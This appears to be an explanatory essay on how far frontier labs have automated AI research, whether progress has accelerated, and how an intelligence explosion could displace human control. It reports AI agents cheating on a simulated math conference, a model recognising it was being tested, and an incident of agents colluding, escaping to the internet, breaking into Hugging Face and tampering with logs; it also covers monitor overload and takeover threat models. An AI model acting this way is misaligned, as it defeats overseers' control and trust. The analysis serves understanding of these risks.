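Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 was "AI-led", meaning that AI did it with only high-level supervision. The paper also measures how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company allocates its compute.

The share had been 1% five months earlier. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the date depends on the shape of the curve, and two data points aren't enough to determine that. The share rose by an average of about five percentage points a month, and at that rate it would reach 100% in November 2027. The ratio of AI-led work to other work roughly doubled every month, and if that continued,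 AI would lead 90% of the work by about January 2027. If the remaining work is harder to automate, the share could instead level off.

A rise in AI's share of the work doesn't necessarily mean that people are doing less. Suppose a company's staff complete 100 projects a month, and AI agents then add 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have done. AI now does 26% of the projects, but staff still do the original 100. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that 27% of the work its staff did with Claude wouldn't have happened without it, and that most of them could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. The extra work can still be valuable. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of software error by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years.

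In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked. These figures measure how much the agents are used rather than how much they produce, because an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

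OpenAI's data on how much help the agents need are more informative. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. That may understate their role in planning, because an important decision can take only a sentence, but OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August, though they also had much more compute than in 2025. One sign that the agents do help is that attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours several teams held for colleagues whose experiments wouldn't run. One team stopped holding them.

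Chan and colleagues concluded in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that no single figure can measure automation well. They recommend combining records of how researchers spend their time with company-wide data, such as how research spending is divided between staff and capital. The share spent on compute would rise if AI were replacing researchers, but it would also rise if a company simply bought more chips, so it should be read alongside the other measures. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share the most sensitive numbers only with governments or auditors.

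### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A July note from METR (2026) lists some possible reasons. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. It may also speed people up more than twentyfold on code that nobody would have written before and that is only 5–20% as valuable as normal code. Some researchers may also have AI write code for fun, even though it does nothing for their research.

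Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless thinks the figure suggests that researchers are more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree. A researcher might spend half the day coding and half on everything else, with each experiment needing a fixed amount of both. If coding took no time, the researcher could spend the whole day on everything else and run twice as many experiments, but that would require only twice as much code, not eight times as much. So if the extra code is useful, AI must either be speeding up the rest of the job too or letting people replace some of it with code, for instance by testing many ideas instead of thinking hard about a few. But some of the extra code may not be useful. One commenter on Kwa's post said they could test product ideas much faster than before but found good ones about as often.

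Even a reliable figure for staff productivity would not show how much faster AI is improving, because research also needs compute. METR guesses in a note that overall progress would double if researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the figure at about five. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, ten times the gain it observed. Redwood thinks that estimate is much too high. If staff really were four times as productive in the spring, progress had already doubled by METR's guess but had hardly sped up by Anthropic's. METR later found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which fits the lower guesses better, provided that AI caused the doubling.

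### Research with a score to aim for

Agents do best when somebody else has set the goal and a computer can measure the result. Anthropic tests each model it releases by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code run three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

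In another experiment, Anthropic left more of the research to the agents. They had to find out how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, where the strong model does no better than its supervisor, to 100%, where it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, which it would have to do before it could help a company build its next frontier model.

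Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is stronger evidence than success on a single problem, but someone had already identified each fault and built a test for it, which is a large part of safety research. Anthropic, where the agents worked, adds that the tests are proxies for how models behave in real use, and that the fixes may have damaged abilities nobody measured. It also didn't test whether the fixes would survive extensive further training.

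### Research without a score

Researchers make most of their hard decisions before they have a result to score. Some AI-written papers have passed peer review at conferences and workshops, which suggests that AI can make those decisions too. This evidence is limited because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted, and because reviewers are inconsistent. When two committees at the leading conference NeurIPS judged the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

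In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method that they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a good unpublished paper, so it can't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote that paper, who have spent months on the question, then grade the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

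One of the two papers was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is getting data unlike what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, along with chips for experiments, access to the web and $3,000 to spend on model use. It could also start helper agents and ask AI reviewers for comments.

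The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, but the engineering had gone well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People only had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

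The agents' main weakness was their judgement. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but they abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human reviewers. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

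If AI reviewers can already recognise bad research, developers might be able to use their verdicts to train better researchers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but note that both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers can recognise good work or would have rejected any paper.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approaches. The team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who already doubted that AI would quickly automate AI research. But the faults the team describes are easy to see in the agents' logs, and a rerun of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all of the same faults. Both companies have since released better models, so the results describe agents as of summer 2026.

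It is also unclear how much frontier development depends on this kind of research, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic thinks a relatively small part does. It says that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, an agent could fail a shadow evaluation badly and still speed up AI development a great deal.

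### Choosing between ideas

An agent that can't plan a good research project might still recognise one. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs it would reach 60% or more about one time in thirty. Newer models did no better. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports a November rerun in which two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

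Anthropic got more encouraging results from a test of smaller decisions. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had made a poor choice, such as while debugging a training run that kept crashing. Models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, these results don't show that models have better judgement overall, but the improvement suggests that they are learning something useful.

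The two tests may have different results because they involve different kinds of choice. A researcher who picks the wrong way to debug a training run will usually find out within hours. It can take years to find out whether a research proposal was good, so models get much less practice with clear feedback. The "right" answers in *TASTE* are also expert opinions, and a model might sometimes be right to disagree with them. Even so, a company would need AI to have good judgement about research proposals before it could let AI decide how to use its chips, and the rerun showed no sign that newer models are acquiring it.

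### What the mathematics shows

The best evidence that AI can do original research comes from mathematics. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the models found the proof on 18 October and the next day had a version that a computer could check. Some of AI's results in mathematics took more than brute force. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that an AI's counterexample to the conjecture was very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by blind search.

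Proving a hard theorem takes some of the judgement that Opus 4.8 lacked in the shadow evaluations, because the prover has to decide which intermediate results to aim for and when to give up on an approach. These proofs are a reason to expect newer models to do better at open-ended AI research too.

But mathematicians had already chosen the questions and knew the answers would matter. Checking an answer also takes far fewer resources than in AI research, as it did for the Fermat proof, so a system can try thousands of bad ideas and keep the one that works. Companies have more reason to announce the problems their models solve than the ones they don't, so these announcements don't show how often AI succeeds.

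A major result in computer science needn't speed up AI. An Anthropic model found a faster way to solve 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). Many computer scientists had assumed that no method could take substantially fewer than about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for a list of *n* numbers. The new method takes about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup>. For a list of a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any overhead the method adds. The result would do almost nothing to make AI training cheaper.

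### Has progress sped up?

If AI's help matters as much as the companies suggest, their models should be improving faster. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the ECI had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the old one, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. The new record is about 20 points above the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, which is about 154 in Epoch AI's data. That is six points more than the trend predicts for a year, but the difference could be measurement error, since the plausible range for Gemini 3 Pro alone runs from 151.5 to 158.4. Records also tend to come in jumps, so one large gain doesn't show that progress has sped up.

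Anthropic also cites the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete, which it says has been doubling every four months instead of every seven. Its examples don't show this speedup very well. Its models went from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to 90-minute tasks a year later, a 22-fold gain, and then to 12-hour tasks after another year, an eightfold gain. The tests are also running short of sufficiently hard tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

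METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence, because it includes models that the company hasn't released. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

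Anthropic had come close to the same conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

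Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that its progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued as before, though someone who looked only at released models could argue for it. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and favours a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On that view, the underlying acceleration is real but smaller than METR's headline figure.

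The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), accepts the acceleration but doubts that AI assistance caused it. The pace of frontier progress also nearly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and agents were then too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. So each company may have sped up once, when it learned to train reasoning models at large scale, and Anthropic may have learned this later.

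METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably had a large influence in late 2025, and it only guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR has seen internal evidence that nostalgebraist hasn't, so its guess deserves some weight. But Anthropic redacted much of that evidence, and the public data fit either explanation.

According to Globaia's summary of METR's account, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping people, and AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the core of model training by itself, though researchers see "signs of life". In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before AI research is fully automated.

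### Telling a loop from a bigger budget

A self-improvement loop, a bigger budget and a new training method can all make progress faster, but they should leave different traces.

| Cause | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| More spending | Progress speeds up in step with compute and staff, and slows when their growth slows |
| A new training method | The pace rises once and stays there; other developers speed up when they adopt the method |
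| A self-improvement loop | Progress for a given amount of compute and staff keeps getting faster, with a further rise after researchers start using each better model |

These causes can also act together. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain what happened at Anthropic, so the main remaining candidates are a new method and the loop.

Another year of data should help to distinguish the two explanations. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year. If that pace came from a one-off change in method, they should gain another 29 points in the year to November 2027. If the loop instead makes the pace double again over that year, they should gain about 42. The gap between the two forecasts would be less than three points after six months, too small to measure reliably, but about 13 after a year.

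The timing of each acceleration would also help show whether AI caused it. Researchers need time to learn what a new model can do, and their next model may take three months to train. If Mythos Preview sped up research from the spring of 2026, most of the benefit would appear in models that finished training in the autumn or later. Companies could check this by recording when researchers first had access to each model and which parts of the work then got faster. If AI is responsible, coding and running experiments should speed up first, and choosing what to work on last.

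## From faster AI research to the displacement of humanity

Even if another year of data shows that AI companies have a self-sustaining loop, people outside them might notice little more than better coding tools. AI threatens human control only if it becomes good at things that matter outside the laboratory and people then lose the ability to correct it. Aschenbrenner expects the gains to spread quickly. In his essay series Situational Awareness, he predicts that superintelligent AI will soon solve robotics, make dramatic leaps in other sciences within years and probably give its owners a decisive military advantage. Others think AI research could keep accelerating while progress stayed slow almost everywhere else.

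### How research could speed up alone

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. Better algorithms can raise both, but only the narrow capabilities feed back into research. This feedback loop could therefore sustain itself even if models never got better at, for example, negotiating contracts.

Broad capabilities accelerate too if enough of each improvement in algorithms carries over to them. Suppose the feedback loop makes algorithms improve about 15% faster with every doubling of algorithmic efficiency, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.2 in the growth equation. After ten doublings, algorithms are improving four times as fast as at first. How fast broad capabilities are improving by then depends on how much the carry-over has shrunk over those doublings.

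| Carry-over lost with each doubling | Pace of algorithmic progress after ten doublings | Pace of broad progress after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times the original | 4 times the original |
| 10% | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| 20% | 4 times | 0.4 times |

In the bottom row, AI research has sped up enormously, but AI is improving at everything else less than half as fast as before. The dividing line is a loss of about 13% per doubling.

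Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Computers can quickly check results in programming, mathematics and optimisation, but data on messier work is scarce. They expect AI to solve old mathematical puzzles while making slow progress in less self-contained fields. This resembles what happened in 2026, when AI proved famous theorems but, according to Patel, still couldn't do his video editor's job.

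They also acknowledge that dividing capabilities so cleanly is a strong simplification. They see no sign on the ECI that carry-over is falling, because scores have risen steadily with each doubling of compute. But benchmarks tend to use tasks with answers that are easy to score, so a slowdown on other tasks might not show up.

### Reed's argument from practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) explains why broad progress might lag. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed doesn't dispute that AI may soon automate AI research, but he doubts that automated researchers in a data centre, largely cut off from the economy, could produce a system that cures Alzheimer's disease or runs a Fortune 500 company.

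Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies lack the data to let it practise most things. The internet contains huge amounts of actual code, but for most other work it has only descriptions and advice. A model can read many political biographies without seeing the steps anyone took to win an election. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example wouldn't help a model with tasks for which it had no examples.

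Simulated practice has a similar problem, because the automated researchers would need to know whether the practice was improving the real skill. Reed cites evidence that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. If the gap is that large in programming, it could be much larger in management or diplomacy.

He adds, more tentatively, that some data can't exist before AI enters the market. Customers reveal what they want partly by choosing between products they can buy, so even a perfect simulator would lack that information. The economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek made similar arguments against central planning.

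Reed therefore expects broad superintelligence to require years of selling AI to one industry after another and learning from where the AI fails. AI companies could instead recreate parts of the economy, for instance by building factories and recording the workers, but that would also be slow and expensive. He concludes that AI policy's growing focus on what happens inside the companies "may well be misplaced".

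### Why the gains might spread anyway

The best reply is that an AI needn't practise every job in advance if it can learn new ones quickly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover a way for models to keep learning from very few examples after release. A model using this method could start an unfamiliar job badly but soon become good at it, as a new employee does.

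Reed answers that nobody could choose the best learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on, and that evolution had such a set. But people can learn calculus and company law, which weren't among the problems our ancestors faced. A data centre can also provide plenty of varied problems, such as unfamiliar games, new programming languages and unanalysed scientific data. Methods that worked on all of these would probably help with other jobs too. The AI would still have to spend some time on each job, so Reed's bottleneck wouldn't disappear, but it might last weeks instead of years.

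AI companies also have contact with the outside world through their users. *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind (2026), suggests that regular use by millions or billions of people could supply training data just beyond a model's current abilities. Reed says AI needs deployment, which is already well under way. The companies may not learn much from it, though, because someone who asks a chatbot for advice on a negotiation seldom reports how the negotiation went.

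Reed also points to how laborious training has become. At Mechanize, a company that makes training exercises for AI, an engineer spends about a week on an exercise that fixes one observed failure. This is weaker evidence about a world with automated researchers, because a workforce equivalent to 40,000 people, working at the same rate, could fix about two million failures a year. But something would still have to find the failures and judge the fixes, and for many jobs that means going back to the real world.

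Reed is probably right that an isolated data centre couldn't master everything. His argument is less reassuring about control, because breaking into computer systems is one of the most dangerous skills, and AI can practise it on computers.

### Four routes and several obstacles

Google DeepMind describes a superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, which is a higher bar than beating any one person. *From AGI to ASI* considers four routes from human-level AI to that point:

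- more compute, bigger models and more data
- a new kind of algorithm
- large groups of cooperating agents
- recursive self-improvement

AI developers can pursue all of these routes at once, and progress on one can help with the others. This matters for Reed's argument because a group of agents could be superhuman even if none of them is a genius. If models can already do a job about as well as people, research that makes them cheaper to run lets a company put far more of them to work. *From AGI to ASI* cites a rough estimate that the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year. A narrow acceleration could therefore let companies use models' existing broad skills on a much larger scale without improving those skills.

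The report also lists obstacles, one of which is that models learn mostly from concepts people have already formed. A model trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to work out general relativity. If AI has to form new concepts from its own observations, it will have to test them against the physical world, and thinking faster doesn't speed up chemical reactions.

Another obstacle is that nobody knows how to measure general ability far beyond the human level. *From AGI to ASI* describes an experiment in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. When the work got difficult, one agent found a bug that let it claim credit for a problem it hadn't solved, and others copied it. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The cheating is a small example of the problem Reed has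 in mind, because the group's score rose even though its mathematics hadn't improved.

The report describes possible ways around each of these obstacles, such as using simulations to supply missing data, but leaves open whether the obstacles would stop progress or only slow it.

### What this means for bundling

An AI that was brilliant at AI research but poor at everything else would be much less of a threat than one that combined runaway research skill with the autonomy, generality and intelligence Aguirre describes. The narrower AI might design an excellent successor, but it would know too little about people, money and institutions to achieve its goals in the wider world.

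If Reed is right, displacement would happen slowly and in public, because AI would have to acquire broad skills by working in hospitals, banks and government offices. Customers would see its mistakes, and regulators could decide where it may work. Keeping research systems away from such jobs would then be a useful safety measure.

But a method for learning quickly on the job would undermine this, because a narrow research system that discovered it could build a broad successor without anyone deciding to combine the two. Companies are also already automating research with general models that know a lot about law, finance and psychology, rather than with narrow systems. Reed's argument would offer much protection only if someone deliberately separated these skills, at some commercial cost.

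### Safety work and institutions fall behind

Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. AI capabilities could outpace safety research, decisions inside companies and public understanding.

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that AI can automate capability research more easily than alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Capability research has clear targets, such as coding benchmarks. The best scores on a version of SWE-bench rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Researchers have no equally good measure of honesty or willingness to accept correction, and they still disagree about what some of these goals mean.

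Alignment tests are also easier to fool than programming tests. A model can't fake a correct solution to a programming problem, but it might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned this in only about 1%.

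Agents have already reduced measurable faults in small models, so automation can speed up some safety research as well. It helps most where a good test exists. Work on problems that nobody knows how to measure is most likely to fall behind, and those problems may include the most serious ones.

Some defences depend on work that AI can't speed up much. In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues give the example of vaccines. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time. Passing laws is also slow. If AI progress became ten times faster, a law that took two years to pass would arrive after twenty years' worth of progress at today's pace.

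### More work than anyone could read

Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read about 100 million words a day, so the agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as their reviewers could read. If the number of agents grew as fast as the world's AI compute has recently, the ratio would reach about a million to one after four years.

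The assumed writing speed is very high. If the same agents wrote ten words a second, as Eth and Davidson assumed, they would produce only about a hundred times as much as the reviewers could read. That is still far too much to review, and companies may run many more than 10,000 agents.

People can oversee the work without reading all of it, just as an auditor doesn't check every receipt, but random checks miss rare events. Reviewers who read one ten-thousandth of the work would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any of a thousand harmful actions. The usual proposal is to have other AI systems pick out what people read, which would work much better. But people would need to be able to trust those systems, and producing trustworthy monitors is itself an alignment problem.

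Lermen adds that people tend to stop double-checking a system that has been right several times in a row. Monitors can currently learn a lot from the reasoning that models write down before acting, but future models might do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read. A company could refuse to build such models, but it would risk falling behind a competitor that built them.

### Flaws that pass to successors

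Today, people design most of the process that produces a new model. If a model did this work, its faults could affect what its successor learned and which tests the successor had to pass. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI might deliberately corrupt every later one.

The number of generations matters as well as the speed. Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that nobody notices and all its successors inherit. The chance that the latest model has such a flaw is about 10% after five generations and about 45% after thirty. A faster loop reaches thirty generations sooner and leaves people less time to study each one. Chan and colleagues point out that people may also lose the expertise to find the flaw because they no longer do the research themselves.

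The concern isn't purely theoretical. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete security tests separately, worked together and got onto the internet without permission. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. The incident shows that current systems sometimes break the limits set for them and interfere with the evidence, which would be especially dangerous in a system that was building its own replacement. It isn't evidence that AI will corrupt later models, because the agents weren't training a successor.

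An AI that wanted its successors to share its aims would first have to solve the alignment problem that Salib describes. That provides some protection, but an AI could still pass flaws on to its successors by accident.

### Larger jumps and decisive leads

A company that finds a serious fault in a model today can go back to an earlier version, retrain the model or pause. Lermen argues that a strongly superhuman system might be able to resist all of these, which would make an alignment failure permanent. People therefore need to find such faults in systems that are capable enough to show them but too weak to prevent their correction.

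A fast takeoff could make that stage very short. If a company released a new model every three months and progress became ten times faster, each model would be ahead of the last by two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Ord worries that with jumps this large, society couldn't learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate capability.

But the size of the jumps is partly a choice. A company could study intermediate versions before training further, and Ord suggests limiting how much capabilities may rise in a month or requiring pauses at certain levels. Capabilities also double at regular intervals in Lermen's simple model, so the model alone doesn't show that the stage would be too short.

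Speed also makes a small lead more valuable. Chan and colleagues argue that the usual checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else. A state with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. Within a country, a leader who could automate the work of officials would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

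A dictatorship run by people with powerful AI would be terrible, but it wouldn't be displacement in the sense used here, because humans would still be in control. The race could still lead to displacement, because it gives everyone a reason to skip safety checks, and the winner might then depend on systems it can't control.

### Capability is not power

The obvious objection is that a very capable system doesn't automatically have money, legal authority or machines to command. The people who know the most about physics don't run the world. An AI would have to persuade, pay or deceive people to get what it needed, and they could refuse.

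This is a good argument against a sudden seizure of power by an AI with little access to the world. It is weaker against a gradual loss of control, because people may hand over power themselves, as the chief executive does in Aguirre's example. The objection would be stronger if companies kept the most capable systems away from money, infrastructure and the training of other models, but those are some of the areas where capable AI is most useful.

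Physical action is also slow. New technologies need experiments, supply chains and often official approval. AI needs electricity, replacement chips and people to repair its data centres. Until robots can do that work, an AI that got rid of people would soon stop running. So even after an explosion in AI research, it would be hard for an AI to cause rapid human extinction and survive. Loss of control might need much less physical action, since much of government, finance and communication already runs on computers. Slow physical work also delays defenders, as the vaccine example shows.

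Another objection is that rivals and defenders will have AI too. Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of capable models could preserve checks on power, and that AI might improve stability in fields where defence has the advantage. In computer security, attackers and defenders could both work at machine speed, but an organisation may still take weeks to approve a fix.

How well this works depends on how quickly others catch up. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month delay would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Defenders' systems might also have the same faults as attackers' systems if both came from the same few developers. And AI systems that kept one another in check wouldn't necessarily leave people in charge, as Yudkowsky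 pointed out to Hanson.

These objections make a sudden displacement less likely, but mostly because they imply that people would have more time to respond. The extra time would help little if governments did nothing with it.

### The September 2026 proposals

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before an explosion starts, because normal policymaking would be too slow afterwards. They would first have frontier companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is progressing and how they supervise it, possibly with independent auditors working inside the companies. They also want governments to develop ways to slow or direct the research, including safety requirements for continued development, isolated environments for some systems, the option to pause particular work in data centres and, in their summary's words, a "speed limit" on capabilities growth. International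 agreements could pace progress if countries had tools to verify compliance, and shared incident reports and clearer rules on deterrence might reduce the risk of war. They also propose emergency plans, better defences against AI-enabled biological attacks, and AI tools that help courts, legislatures and citizens detect abuses of power. They warn that governments could abuse the new powers, for example by slowing every company except a favourite. The reporting requirements look like the best place to start, because they would help show whether an explosion was coming and would be useful even if none came. However, they wouldn't show whether the gains were spreading unless governments also tracked what AI could do in jobs outside the laboratory.

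## How researchers put probabilities on a takeoff

How much governments should spend preparing for an intelligence explosion depends partly on how likely one is. Published estimates of the danger range from under 1% to around 50%, partly because people disagree a lot and partly because many of them were answering different questions.

### What 25 researchers thought

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would amplify every other danger, or that people and institutions couldn't adapt in time.

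But researchers in 16 of the interviews also doubted that growth would be explosive, so at least 11 people must have held both views. These views are consistent because a risk can be unlikely and still be one of the worst. The "20 out of 25" therefore measures how seriously these researchers take the risk, but it is weak evidence of how probable they think it is.

We also can't infer from this sample what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on related topics, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. People found in these ways are more likely than most to have thought about the subject, and perhaps to worry about it.

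Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 157 didn't take part. If all 157 shared the majority's concern, 97% of those invited would hold it, and if none did, 11% would. The researchers wanted to know why people in the field expect what they do, and deliberately looked for people who disagreed. They don't claim to have measured a consensus.

In interviews, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The interviews included only seven current company researchers and nine academics, too few to show how large that split is across the field, but both groups offered explanations for it. Company researchers had watched objections to AI progress fail one after another, and their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Academics remembered decades of broken promises, and one PhD student said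 that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who already expect fast progress also tend to leave universities for the companies, so the split may partly reflect who chooses to work where.

### What each forecast is about

Several prominent people published more precise forecasts in 2026. Clark based his forecast in *Import AI 455* on public evidence, such as a test of reproducing research papers. The best score on that test rose from about 22% to 96% in fifteen months. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

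Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave his forecasts in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). Speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that he puts the three-year odds near 50% if labs fail (*Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*, 2026).

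The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions.

| Forecaster | Event | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no humans involved | By the end of 2028 | 60% or more |
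| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | In 2027 | Slightly over 50% |
| Kokotajlo | An explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | "Full automation" | By 2040 | 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if developers don't slow down | Within a year of November 2026 | About one in three |
| Christiano | AI taking over | Within a year of November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% |
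| Christiano | AI taking over, if AI companies take no proactive steps | Within three years | Near 50% |
| Expert panel | Most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists | Before 2100 | 80%, with a median date of 2050 if it happens |

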